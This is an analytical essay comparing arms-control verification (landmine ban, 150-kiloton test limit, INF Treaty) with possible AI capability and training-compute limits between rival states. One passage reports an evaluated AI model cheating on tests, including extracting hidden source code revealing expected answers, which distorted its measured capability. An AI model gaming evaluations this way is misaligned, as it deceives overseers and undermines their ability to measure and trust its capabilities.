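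The Mine Ban Convention forbids mines that explode when a person steps on or approaches them, but allows anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia's neighbours began to want mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention doesn't provide for that.

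The five governments that withdrew from the Mine Ban Convention gave six months' notice instead of cheating, and more than 150 members have stayed. Finland's mines give Portugal no reason to want its own, so one member's exit can't push others to leave in the way a rival's exit might. The convention is therefore weaker evidence about agreements between rivals, since Russia, the state Finland is worried about, was never a member.

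### Measuring a 150-kiloton limit

Small measurement errors can cause serious problems for a numerical limit, as the 150-kiloton ceiling on nuclear tests illustrates. Suppose seismologists can estimate a test's yield to within a factor of two, which by convention means that the true yield lies between half and double the estimate 95% of the time.

These errors multiply rather than add, so the calculation uses logarithms. If the errors follow a normal curve, 95 per cent of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is ln 2 ÷ 1.96, or 0.354. Suppose the United States raises the alarm when its estimate passes 200 kilotons, to leave some margin.

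- A lawful test of 150 kilotons is ln(200/150) = 0.288 below the alarm, or 0.81 standard deviations. It sets off the alarm 21 per cent of the time.
- An unlawful test of 225 kilotons is ln(225/200) = 0.118 above the alarm, or 0.33 standard deviations. It escapes 37 per cent of the time.

Raising the estimated yield that triggers an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more violations go undetected. An alarm set at 150 kilotons would detect 87 per cent of the 225-kiloton tests but would also go off for half of the lawful tests at the limit. Set at 300 kilotons, it would almost never go off for a lawful test but would miss 79 per cent of the 225-kiloton tests. *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* therefore treats the response to this evidence as partly a policy judgement, which depends on how much a violation would matter as well as on how uncertain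 the data are.

Better measurement reduces both mistakes at once. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the historical range of error. The government quoted a factor of two. Most seismologists thought that newer methods would bring it down to about 1.5, and at the American test site in Nevada they had already reached 1.3. Part of the gain came simply from combining methods, since three independent estimates, each good to a factor of two, are together good to about 1.5. With the alarm kept at 200 kilotons, the results are:

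| Accuracy of the estimate | Lawful 150-kiloton test sets off the alarm | 225-kiloton test escapes | 300-kiloton test escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 21% | 37% | 13% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 8% | 28% | 2.5% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 2% | 19% | 0.1% |

A state that cheats repeatedly has to escape detection every time. If measurements are accurate to within a factor of two, three tests of 225 kilotons would all go undetected only 5 per cent of the time. But ten lawful tests at the limit would produce at least one false alarm 90 per cent of the time, so a single alarm is poor evidence of cheating. A series of tests provides much better evidence, because in ten tests a state at the limit should set off about two alarms and a state testing at 225 kilotons about six.

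This reasoning works only if the errors are random. If every estimate is too high for the same reason, more tests do not correct the error. The geological difference that misled American analysts caused this kind of error, because the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits it well. If estimates were 50 per cent too high, a lawful 150-kiloton test would look on average like a 225-kiloton one and would set off the alarm 63 per cent of the time.

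### The real accusations

In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should be estimated slightly too high, so about twenty tests at the limit would explain the ten. Statistical studies of the whole series, including one by an American weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit.

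The Defense Department told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. A 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 kilotons or below, and the chance of this happening twice in a row would be about 1 in 1,600.

People's views of the evidence tended to follow their views of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported sceptics' complaints that the limit was basically unverifiable and would preserve a Soviet advantage in large warheads. On the other side, van der Vink and Paine argued that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty to keep American testing going. The complaint about large warheads was reasonable, but better seismology couldn't have answered it.

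More access did settle the argument about measurement. Engineers had developed a way to measure the size of an explosion to within a factor of about 1.3, using the speed at which the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole beside the bomb. But this method required foreigners to be at the test site. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, and the long-delayed ratification followed that year.

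### Does zero remove the problem?

Under a ban on all nuclear explosions, monitors only have to detect an explosion and show that it was nuclear, not estimate its size. This gets harder as explosions get smaller, because they can be confused with many more earthquakes and mining blasts, and a state can muffle a small test by firing it in a large underground cavity.

In 1988 virtually all experts agreed that seismologists could reliably monitor nuclear tests above 10 kilotons, even if a country was determined to cheat. Seismologists could not reliably monitor tests below one or two kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that monitoring would always be uncertain below some size, even under a total ban, and suggested starting with a ceiling of 10 kilotons and lowering it as experience accumulated. Negotiators can set a ceiling at a level that can be monitored reliably, whereas a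 total ban always covers some tests too small to detect. Whether this matters depends on how much a state could learn from such a small explosion.

The two test bans cover the same activity, so they offer the closest thing in the record to a fair comparison of a numerical limit with an outright ban. Both led to accusations, and in this case zero has not made breaches easier to establish, although it is easier to remember than 150 kilotons. The disputes about the threshold were over the size of explosions that everyone agreed had happened, and joint measurement resolved them. In the dispute over China's alleged test in 2020, the two governments disagree about whether there was a nuclear explosion at all, and there is an older, underlying disagreement about which reactions count as one.

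### When states agree to limits

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare, even though it would save both sides so much money, because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their own side win a war. Fear of cheating isn't enough to explain the rarity, they argue, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

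They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In simplified notation, a deal that relies on the rival's own intelligence can hold if

*d* × [*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *d* × *s* × *G* − *k*

Here *d* is again the weight on the future, *s* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and *t* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *R* is the largest reward for compliance possible under the deal, *G* is the benefit of having the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of building them. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

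Suppose *d* is 0.8, *s* is 0.2, *R* is 10 and *k* is 1. If the weapons would win 30, the rival has to detect about a third of unfinished efforts for the deal to hold, but if they would win only 15, no detection is needed. Coe and Vaynman therefore think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter much less against a rival with a hundred than against a disarmed one.

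This result is awkward for advocates of total bans, but it leaves out an advantage that the INF negotiators found in a limit of zero. Inspectors can prove a breach of a ban by finding a single missile, whereas under a numerical limit they must also know about all the others. So although a ban needs a better chance of detection, each sighting is stronger evidence of a breach. Which effect is larger probably depends on the weapon.

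When states can't verify an arms deal with their own intelligence, they need inspectors, and the inspections must not reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces for forbidden weapons, but he lived there and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed the inspectors even after his weapons programmes had stopped, and Washington took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out.

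The INF Treaty became possible when negotiators found a less revealing way to inspect. The United States at first demanded access to any site at any time, but dropped this demand when American officials realised they couldn't accept the same from Soviet inspectors. The final arrangement included a sensor at one missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals resisted inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect real secrets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political changes, such as new leaders, can make agreements with intensive verification possible between states that expect each other to deceive.

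*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) looks at whether outsiders can tell the military versions of 24 technologies from the civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Cheating is easier to detect when outsiders can tell the versions apart. Wide use makes inspections more dangerous, because inspectors see more than they need to check compliance.

By the 1970s, long-range missiles were easy to tell apart from civilian rockets and had few other uses. A proposed freeze had failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union launched its missiles and space rockets from the same sites with the same boosters. The missiles later moved into silos, which set them apart from space rockets. Civilian and military nuclear materials are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they have few other uses, so governments were willing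 to let inspectors see them. Limits are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian versions look the same and the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", and put cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, spacecraft in it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons, but they could not agree on how to prove that a craft able to repair a satellite wouldn't destroy one. Soviet negotiators also kept asking for limits on the American Space Shuttle.

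The only treaty in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no means of verification. This fits the theory, but the dead zone contains only five technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe already knew how the negotiations had gone when they graded the technologies. The two studies also disagree somewhat about why SALT succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, but in both accounts each side could more easily see what the other had.

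### Kind or observability?

In these cases, how easily other states could observe a weapon explains compliance better than whether the limit was a ceiling or a ban. The INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both banned a class of weapon, but the results differed. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their INF missiles under inspection, and Russia's later breach came to light, while the Soviet biological weapons programme grew for years behind civilian institutes. Ceilings on battleships and missile silos worked fairly well without inspectors because both were large and slow to build.

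However, states don't always respond to the breaches they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the United States is usually reluctant to act on other states' violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five years between the American accusation and the exit from the INF Treaty partly support this claim, although the 150-kiloton case shows that the United States could also be too quick to accuse.

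Neither explanation accounts for how most of the treaties ended. Japan gave formal notice in 1934, and Russia and the United States also left their treaties publicly. Each had decided that the limits no longer served it, Japan because of an unequal ratio, Russia because of a new alliance on its border, and the United States because a third state had never joined. In the earlier two-state model, a limit fails if one side prefers an open race, however clear the limit is and however closely the two sides watch each other.

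The form of the limit does seem to affect what happens after a dispute. Members of the conventional forces treaty could redraw a zone, and the parties to the test ceiling could improve their instruments. When the United States and Russia disagreed about a single missile, the missile ban left little room for compromise between allowing some missiles and allowing none. The ban still lasted 31 years. Among the ceilings on ships, missiles and conventional forces, only the one on conventional forces stayed in force as long before Russia left, and Russia had stopped observing it after about 15 years.

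### Weapons that states can spare

Comparisons between numerical limits and bans are distorted because governments choose what to limit and how. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three aims in past negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. Governments have often pursued several at once, so a treaty that reduces the risk of war may also be one side's attempt to restrict the weapons its rival is better at. A ban may last because no government wanted the weapon much.

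Landmines are the clearest example of how support for a ban depends on the weapon's usefulness. Most of the governments that joined the ban expected to fight abroad or not at all, while several states with long, tense borders stayed out. Five members left when they came to expect a land attack. The ban's wording had not changed, so the change in the mines' usefulness must explain the exits. The United States also found intermediate-range missiles easier to give up because it could fire similar ones from ships and aircraft, which the INF Treaty did not cover.

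In a few cases, governments have limited weapons they valued, but with ceilings rather than bans. Battleships were the main measure of naval power when they were limited in 1922, and long-range missiles were central to both superpowers' defence when they were limited in 1972. States may accept only ceilings on weapons they want. It may equally be that ceilings were used because battleships and silos were easy to count, and there are too few cases to distinguish these explanations.

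Advanced AI seems more like battleships than landmines because the United States and China both want it badly. Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone, since military and civilian systems may look alike and governments won't want to show each other how theirs work. They suggest limiting how states use such technology instead of what they possess, although a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast is an extrapolation, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied. The study also excluded components such as microprocessors, so it offers little evidence on whether governments could count AI chips.

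## Measurements of whether AI capability has natural breaks

A capability threshold for AI would apply to what a system can do, which is harder to observe than a battleship or a missile. Agreeing on a threshold would be easier if AI progress contained a gap, meaning a range of capability that systems jump across, so that few fall inside it. For two governments to use such a gap as a firebreak, it would have to be wider than the errors in the tests and fall in the same place for developers in both countries.

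### How the main series work

The best-known series of measurements comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it measures the difficulty of most of them by paying skilled professionals to do them and timing the successful attempts. It runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

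A horizon isn't a boundary between what a system can and can't do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By early 2026 the best systems could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests could no longer clearly measure their ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. The estimate was twice that of the leading model two months earlier, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder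 to measure AI performance*, pointed out that nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that growth was still exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth each year. His figures come from another news outlet, The Information, so they are less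 certain than METR's own. Growth at this rate is very fast, but the figures show no gap.

The research organisation Epoch AI measures progress differently, by using a statistical model to put many tests on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that any single test is informative for only a short time, because bad and extremely bad models both score 0 per cent on it, and good and extremely good models both score 100. The ECI links the tests through systems that have been tested on more than one.

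According to Epoch AI, the top score on this index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this technique have improved by 6 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

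The arrival of reasoning models is the closest thing to a natural break in the index, but it changed the speed of progress more than the level of capability. The largest early step, from o1-mini in September 2024 to o1 that December, was six points, or about five months' progress at the average rate. By the following March, a Google reasoning model held the top score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

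The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether these results represent a new, faster trend.

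Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch's broader index, though it might look like a leap. It also looks less like a leap beside Anthropic's unreleased models. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that progress on the company's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could instead believe that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A foreign government would normally see only the public models, so it could mistake a jump caused by a company's release schedule for a break in the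 technology.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had already debated whether much weaker models showed breaks of this kind. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered that the suddenness might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows both results together, with sharp jumps on pass-or-fail scores and smooth curves on the underlying measures.

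Suppose a system passes a ten-step task only if it gets every step right, and that its chance of success is the same on each step and independent of the others.

| Success on each step | Steps right on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 50 to 70 per cent hardly changes the pass rate, while a smaller increase from 80 to 95 per cent raises it from about 11 to about 60 per cent. Someone who looked only at the last column might think the system had suddenly acquired an ability, when its success rate on each step had been rising steadily.

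The scoring method doesn't explain every jump, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some might be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced pass-or-fail scores on two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. The continuous scores still began to rise only after the model's *training loss*, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain point.

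*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained to add numbers fell into two performance clusters, even on a continuous score, when only their random starting values differed. The gap looks real, but it would be a poor place for a treaty line because two countries could train the same model in the same way and end up on opposite sides by luck.

### Thresholds that move with the test

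Even without a natural gap, governments could set a threshold on one of these scales, but they would have to agree on how to run the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts.

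| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. At one doubling every four months, the difference is about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the figures robust, and it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how much a model cheats. The standard rule also may not be right for every purpose. For example, a treaty limiting hacking ability might be meant to cover the ability a model shows when it breaks into hidden files during a test.

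The software around a model, known as a *harness*, can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The same model would therefore have fallen below a threshold of 80 per cent with the first harness and exceeded it with the second.

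Some choices matter less. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error, though those margins were often wide. The model itself can also change. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) describes AISI's finding that a version of Claude Mythos Preview saved later in its development completed a simulated attack that an earlier version could not. A government could therefore truthfully say that a model had passed inspection while running a more capable version of it.

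OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a threshold works when the evidence is unclear. The company's safety rules include a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, according to a Reuters report, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached this level, and on 1 September it named Astra as its first model to do so. Treating doubt as a reason for caution is sensible for a company regulating itself. It would be more dangerous between rival governments, because one could accuse the other of crossing a threshold merely because it could not rule this out, and the accused could reply just as fairly that nobody had proved anything.

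Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, two years of progress in one year, has the same problem. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the speed-up at about 2 times, but possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

Seismologists checking compliance with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had years to reduce their errors in estimating explosive yield, and yield remained the quantity they had to measure. AI evaluators have to write harder tests every few months because systems keep becoming too capable for the old ones.

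### When a smooth rise has a sudden effect

AI's effects on the world could change suddenly even if its scores improve smoothly. An attacker may gain very little from a cyberattack that is only mostly complete, so a small improvement that lets a system complete the whole attack alone for the first time could have a large effect. If so, a pass-or-fail score measures the right thing, and a jump in that score reflects a real change rather than an artefact of the scoring.

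AISI's *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for testing attacks, are the best evidence for this. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos was the first system to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company. In later tests, Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, Mythos would have succeeded on about 98.4 per cent of steps and GPT-5.5 on 96.3 per cent. A system that succeeded on 90 per cent of steps would finish the whole attack only about 3 per cent of the time, and someone using it would need an expert to step in when it failed.

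However, where the jump comes depends on how people use the system. An attacker who could try 20 times unnoticed would have an even chance of at least one success with the 90 per cent system. If the first failure raised the alarm, using even Mythos would be risky. The tests also began after the attacker had gained initial access to the network, so they left out part of the attack.

AI capability also jumps at different times on different tasks. Mythos later completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial plant, but in only 3 of 10 attempts, so having fewer steps did not make the attack easier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found similar unevenness in the company's own work, where its AI agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those writing one kind of code. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that systems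 handle much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest. Many separate jumps may look like gradual change from outside, because they are spread over several years and practical difficulties reduce their effects.

A more promising candidate for a natural break is the gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that require judgement. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One technical reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by automatic trial and error only when a computer can tell whether it succeeded. But a pass-or-fail result like "none useful" may hide steady improvement. A line here would also be hard to enforce, because someone would have to judge the answers, and Washington and Beijing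 would each want to choose that person.

### Drawing the line by agreement

None of these measurements has found a natural gap that two governments could adopt as a limit, so the governments would have to agree on where to draw a line based on capability. Such a line could still work, since the line between nuclear and conventional weapons also came to depend more on shared expectations than on a physical gap.

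Some events in AI stand out even though the progress behind them is smooth. "No system that can complete this attack without human help" is easier to remember than a score of 150 on an index, and might work as a focal point. To make it a bright line as well, negotiators would have to specify the model version, the harness, the number of attempts and what counts as cheating. These details are mostly matters of degree, and a government could dispute any of them if the result went against it.

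*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has suggested perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) as a smoother measure for pacing AI development. OpenAI has tracked perplexity in its models before their later training. It might give a steadier reading than tests that systems soon outgrow, but no value stands out from the others, so negotiators who used it would have to pick a limit arbitrarily.

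A breach of the line against using nuclear weapons is also easier to detect than a breach of an AI capability line would be. Other governments can see a nuclear explosion in war for themselves, but an AI system can have a dangerous ability for months before anyone outside the developer tests it or sees it used.

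## Training compute as a limit between rival states

Whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold depends on who tests it and how. Training compute is easier to agree on, and developers can calculate it before training begins. However, it is an input to the system and doesn't directly measure what the system can do.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 10¹² parameters trained on 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶, floating-point operations (FLOP).

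Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of about 18.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, about 13,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, and about 130 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time.

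An inspector with the training records can check one method against the other. A foreign government that knows only roughly how many chips a data centre holds has to guess how heavily they were used and for how long. Its estimate could easily be off by more than the factor of two that caused trouble under the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

### Thresholds in law

Several governments already use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. The main American bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released in June.

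| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it requires above the threshold | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish safety plans; serious incidents reported within 15 days | In force |
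| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California, plus outside audits | Not passed |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | About 10²⁶, combined with capability and social impact | Closer scrutiny | In force |
| China's TC260 framework | Reportedly near 10²⁶ | A separate tier for advanced systems | Guidance, not law |

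The Chinese entry is the least certain. Its source is *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a Geneva security institute. The article says that the framework of TC260, a Chinese standards committee, sets its advanced tier "near the same marker" as South Korea's, but it does not quote the framework.

None of these rules prevents anyone from training a larger model. A company that passes 10²⁶ FLOP in California has to publish documents and report accidents, but it can then go on to 10²⁷. The summary of the American bill's discussion draft, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists safety plans, audits and fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, but no ceiling on training. Two governments could agree to begin scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP and still be far from agreeing to ban training above it.

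The 10²⁶ threshold has nevertheless outlasted the order that introduced it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California, New York and the sponsors of the federal draft all kept the number. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as closely tracking the state laws, so the number probably spread by precedent and was not chosen independently each time. Schelling counted precedent among the sources of focal points. The European Union, which had its own debate, chose a threshold ten times lower.

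### Limits on development

Treaty proposals usually set lower thresholds than these laws. The review by Scholefield and colleagues lists proposals of 10²¹ FLOP from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10²³ from Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ from Robert Trager and his co-authors, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. Each is a round number, but people with broadly similar aims chose four different ones. Some of the spread is explained by the different rules they attached to their thresholds. Bilge, for example, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

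The most detailed proposal for an actual ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three bands:

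- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

Existing models trained with more compute than the ban allows could stay in use. According to the draft, there were 50 to 100 of them by mid-2025, and no treaty could recall them because many are freely available for download. The draft would limit further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP and require governments to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities within 120 days.

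According to GCSP, the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, thinks a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP could serve as an "international anchor" for deciding which models need special scrutiny, if they also show capabilities well beyond earlier systems. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be illegal under the MIRI draft but would attract no special attention under this suggestion. The band is also less clear than a single threshold at either end, because two governments could disagree about whether a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP qualifies and whether its capabilities are far enough ahead.

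The band has a better chance of adoption because it requires so little of the two governments. But keeping a limit that requires no sacrifice is little evidence that they would keep a demanding one like the MIRI draft, which would stop both from building the systems they most want. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to agree to the draft.

### Why choose compute

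Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They think it is essential to stop before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well. An inspector can estimate training compute before training starts, because the formula 6 × parameters × tokens uses only figures from the developer's plans.

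MIRI's draft also argues that numerical limits cause fewer disputes, and says treaties often use them to avoid arguments over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". Schelling thought numerical limits caused more disputes, but he had in mind enemies who could hardly communicate, while the draft assumes negotiators who can write a definition of a FLOP. However, the precedent the draft cites is the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, whose clear wording did not prevent years of accusations of violations.

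The hardware for large training runs is also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are easy to find from their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 13,000 chips and would probably be detected, but one of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 130. The limit that MIRI considers safe is therefore much harder to observe than the threshold in American law, and the draft has to compensate by tracking chips from the factory and rewarding whistleblowers.

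The chip supply chain makes such tracking more plausible than it would be for most technologies. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, American companies design most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is trying to replace each of these suppliers. If it succeeds, Washington will lose an independent way to count Chinese chips.

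Inspectors may learn too much, a problem that Coe and Vaynman identified in older arms agreements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The second processors in a data centre could together certify that training a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If someone opened a case, the device would erase the key it uses to sign such statements. No chip with this level of protection exists yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and they want inspectors in data centres until then.

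Another argument for using compute as the limit is that powers of ten stand out. A government that proposed 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to explain why it chose that number, while 10²⁵ seems to need less explanation. The gaps between powers of ten are also so wide that small errors rarely matter. But no power of ten stands out from the others, as the four treaty proposals show. If one side passed 10²⁴, both would see 10²⁵ as the obvious next place to stop, which weakens the deterrent against a breach.

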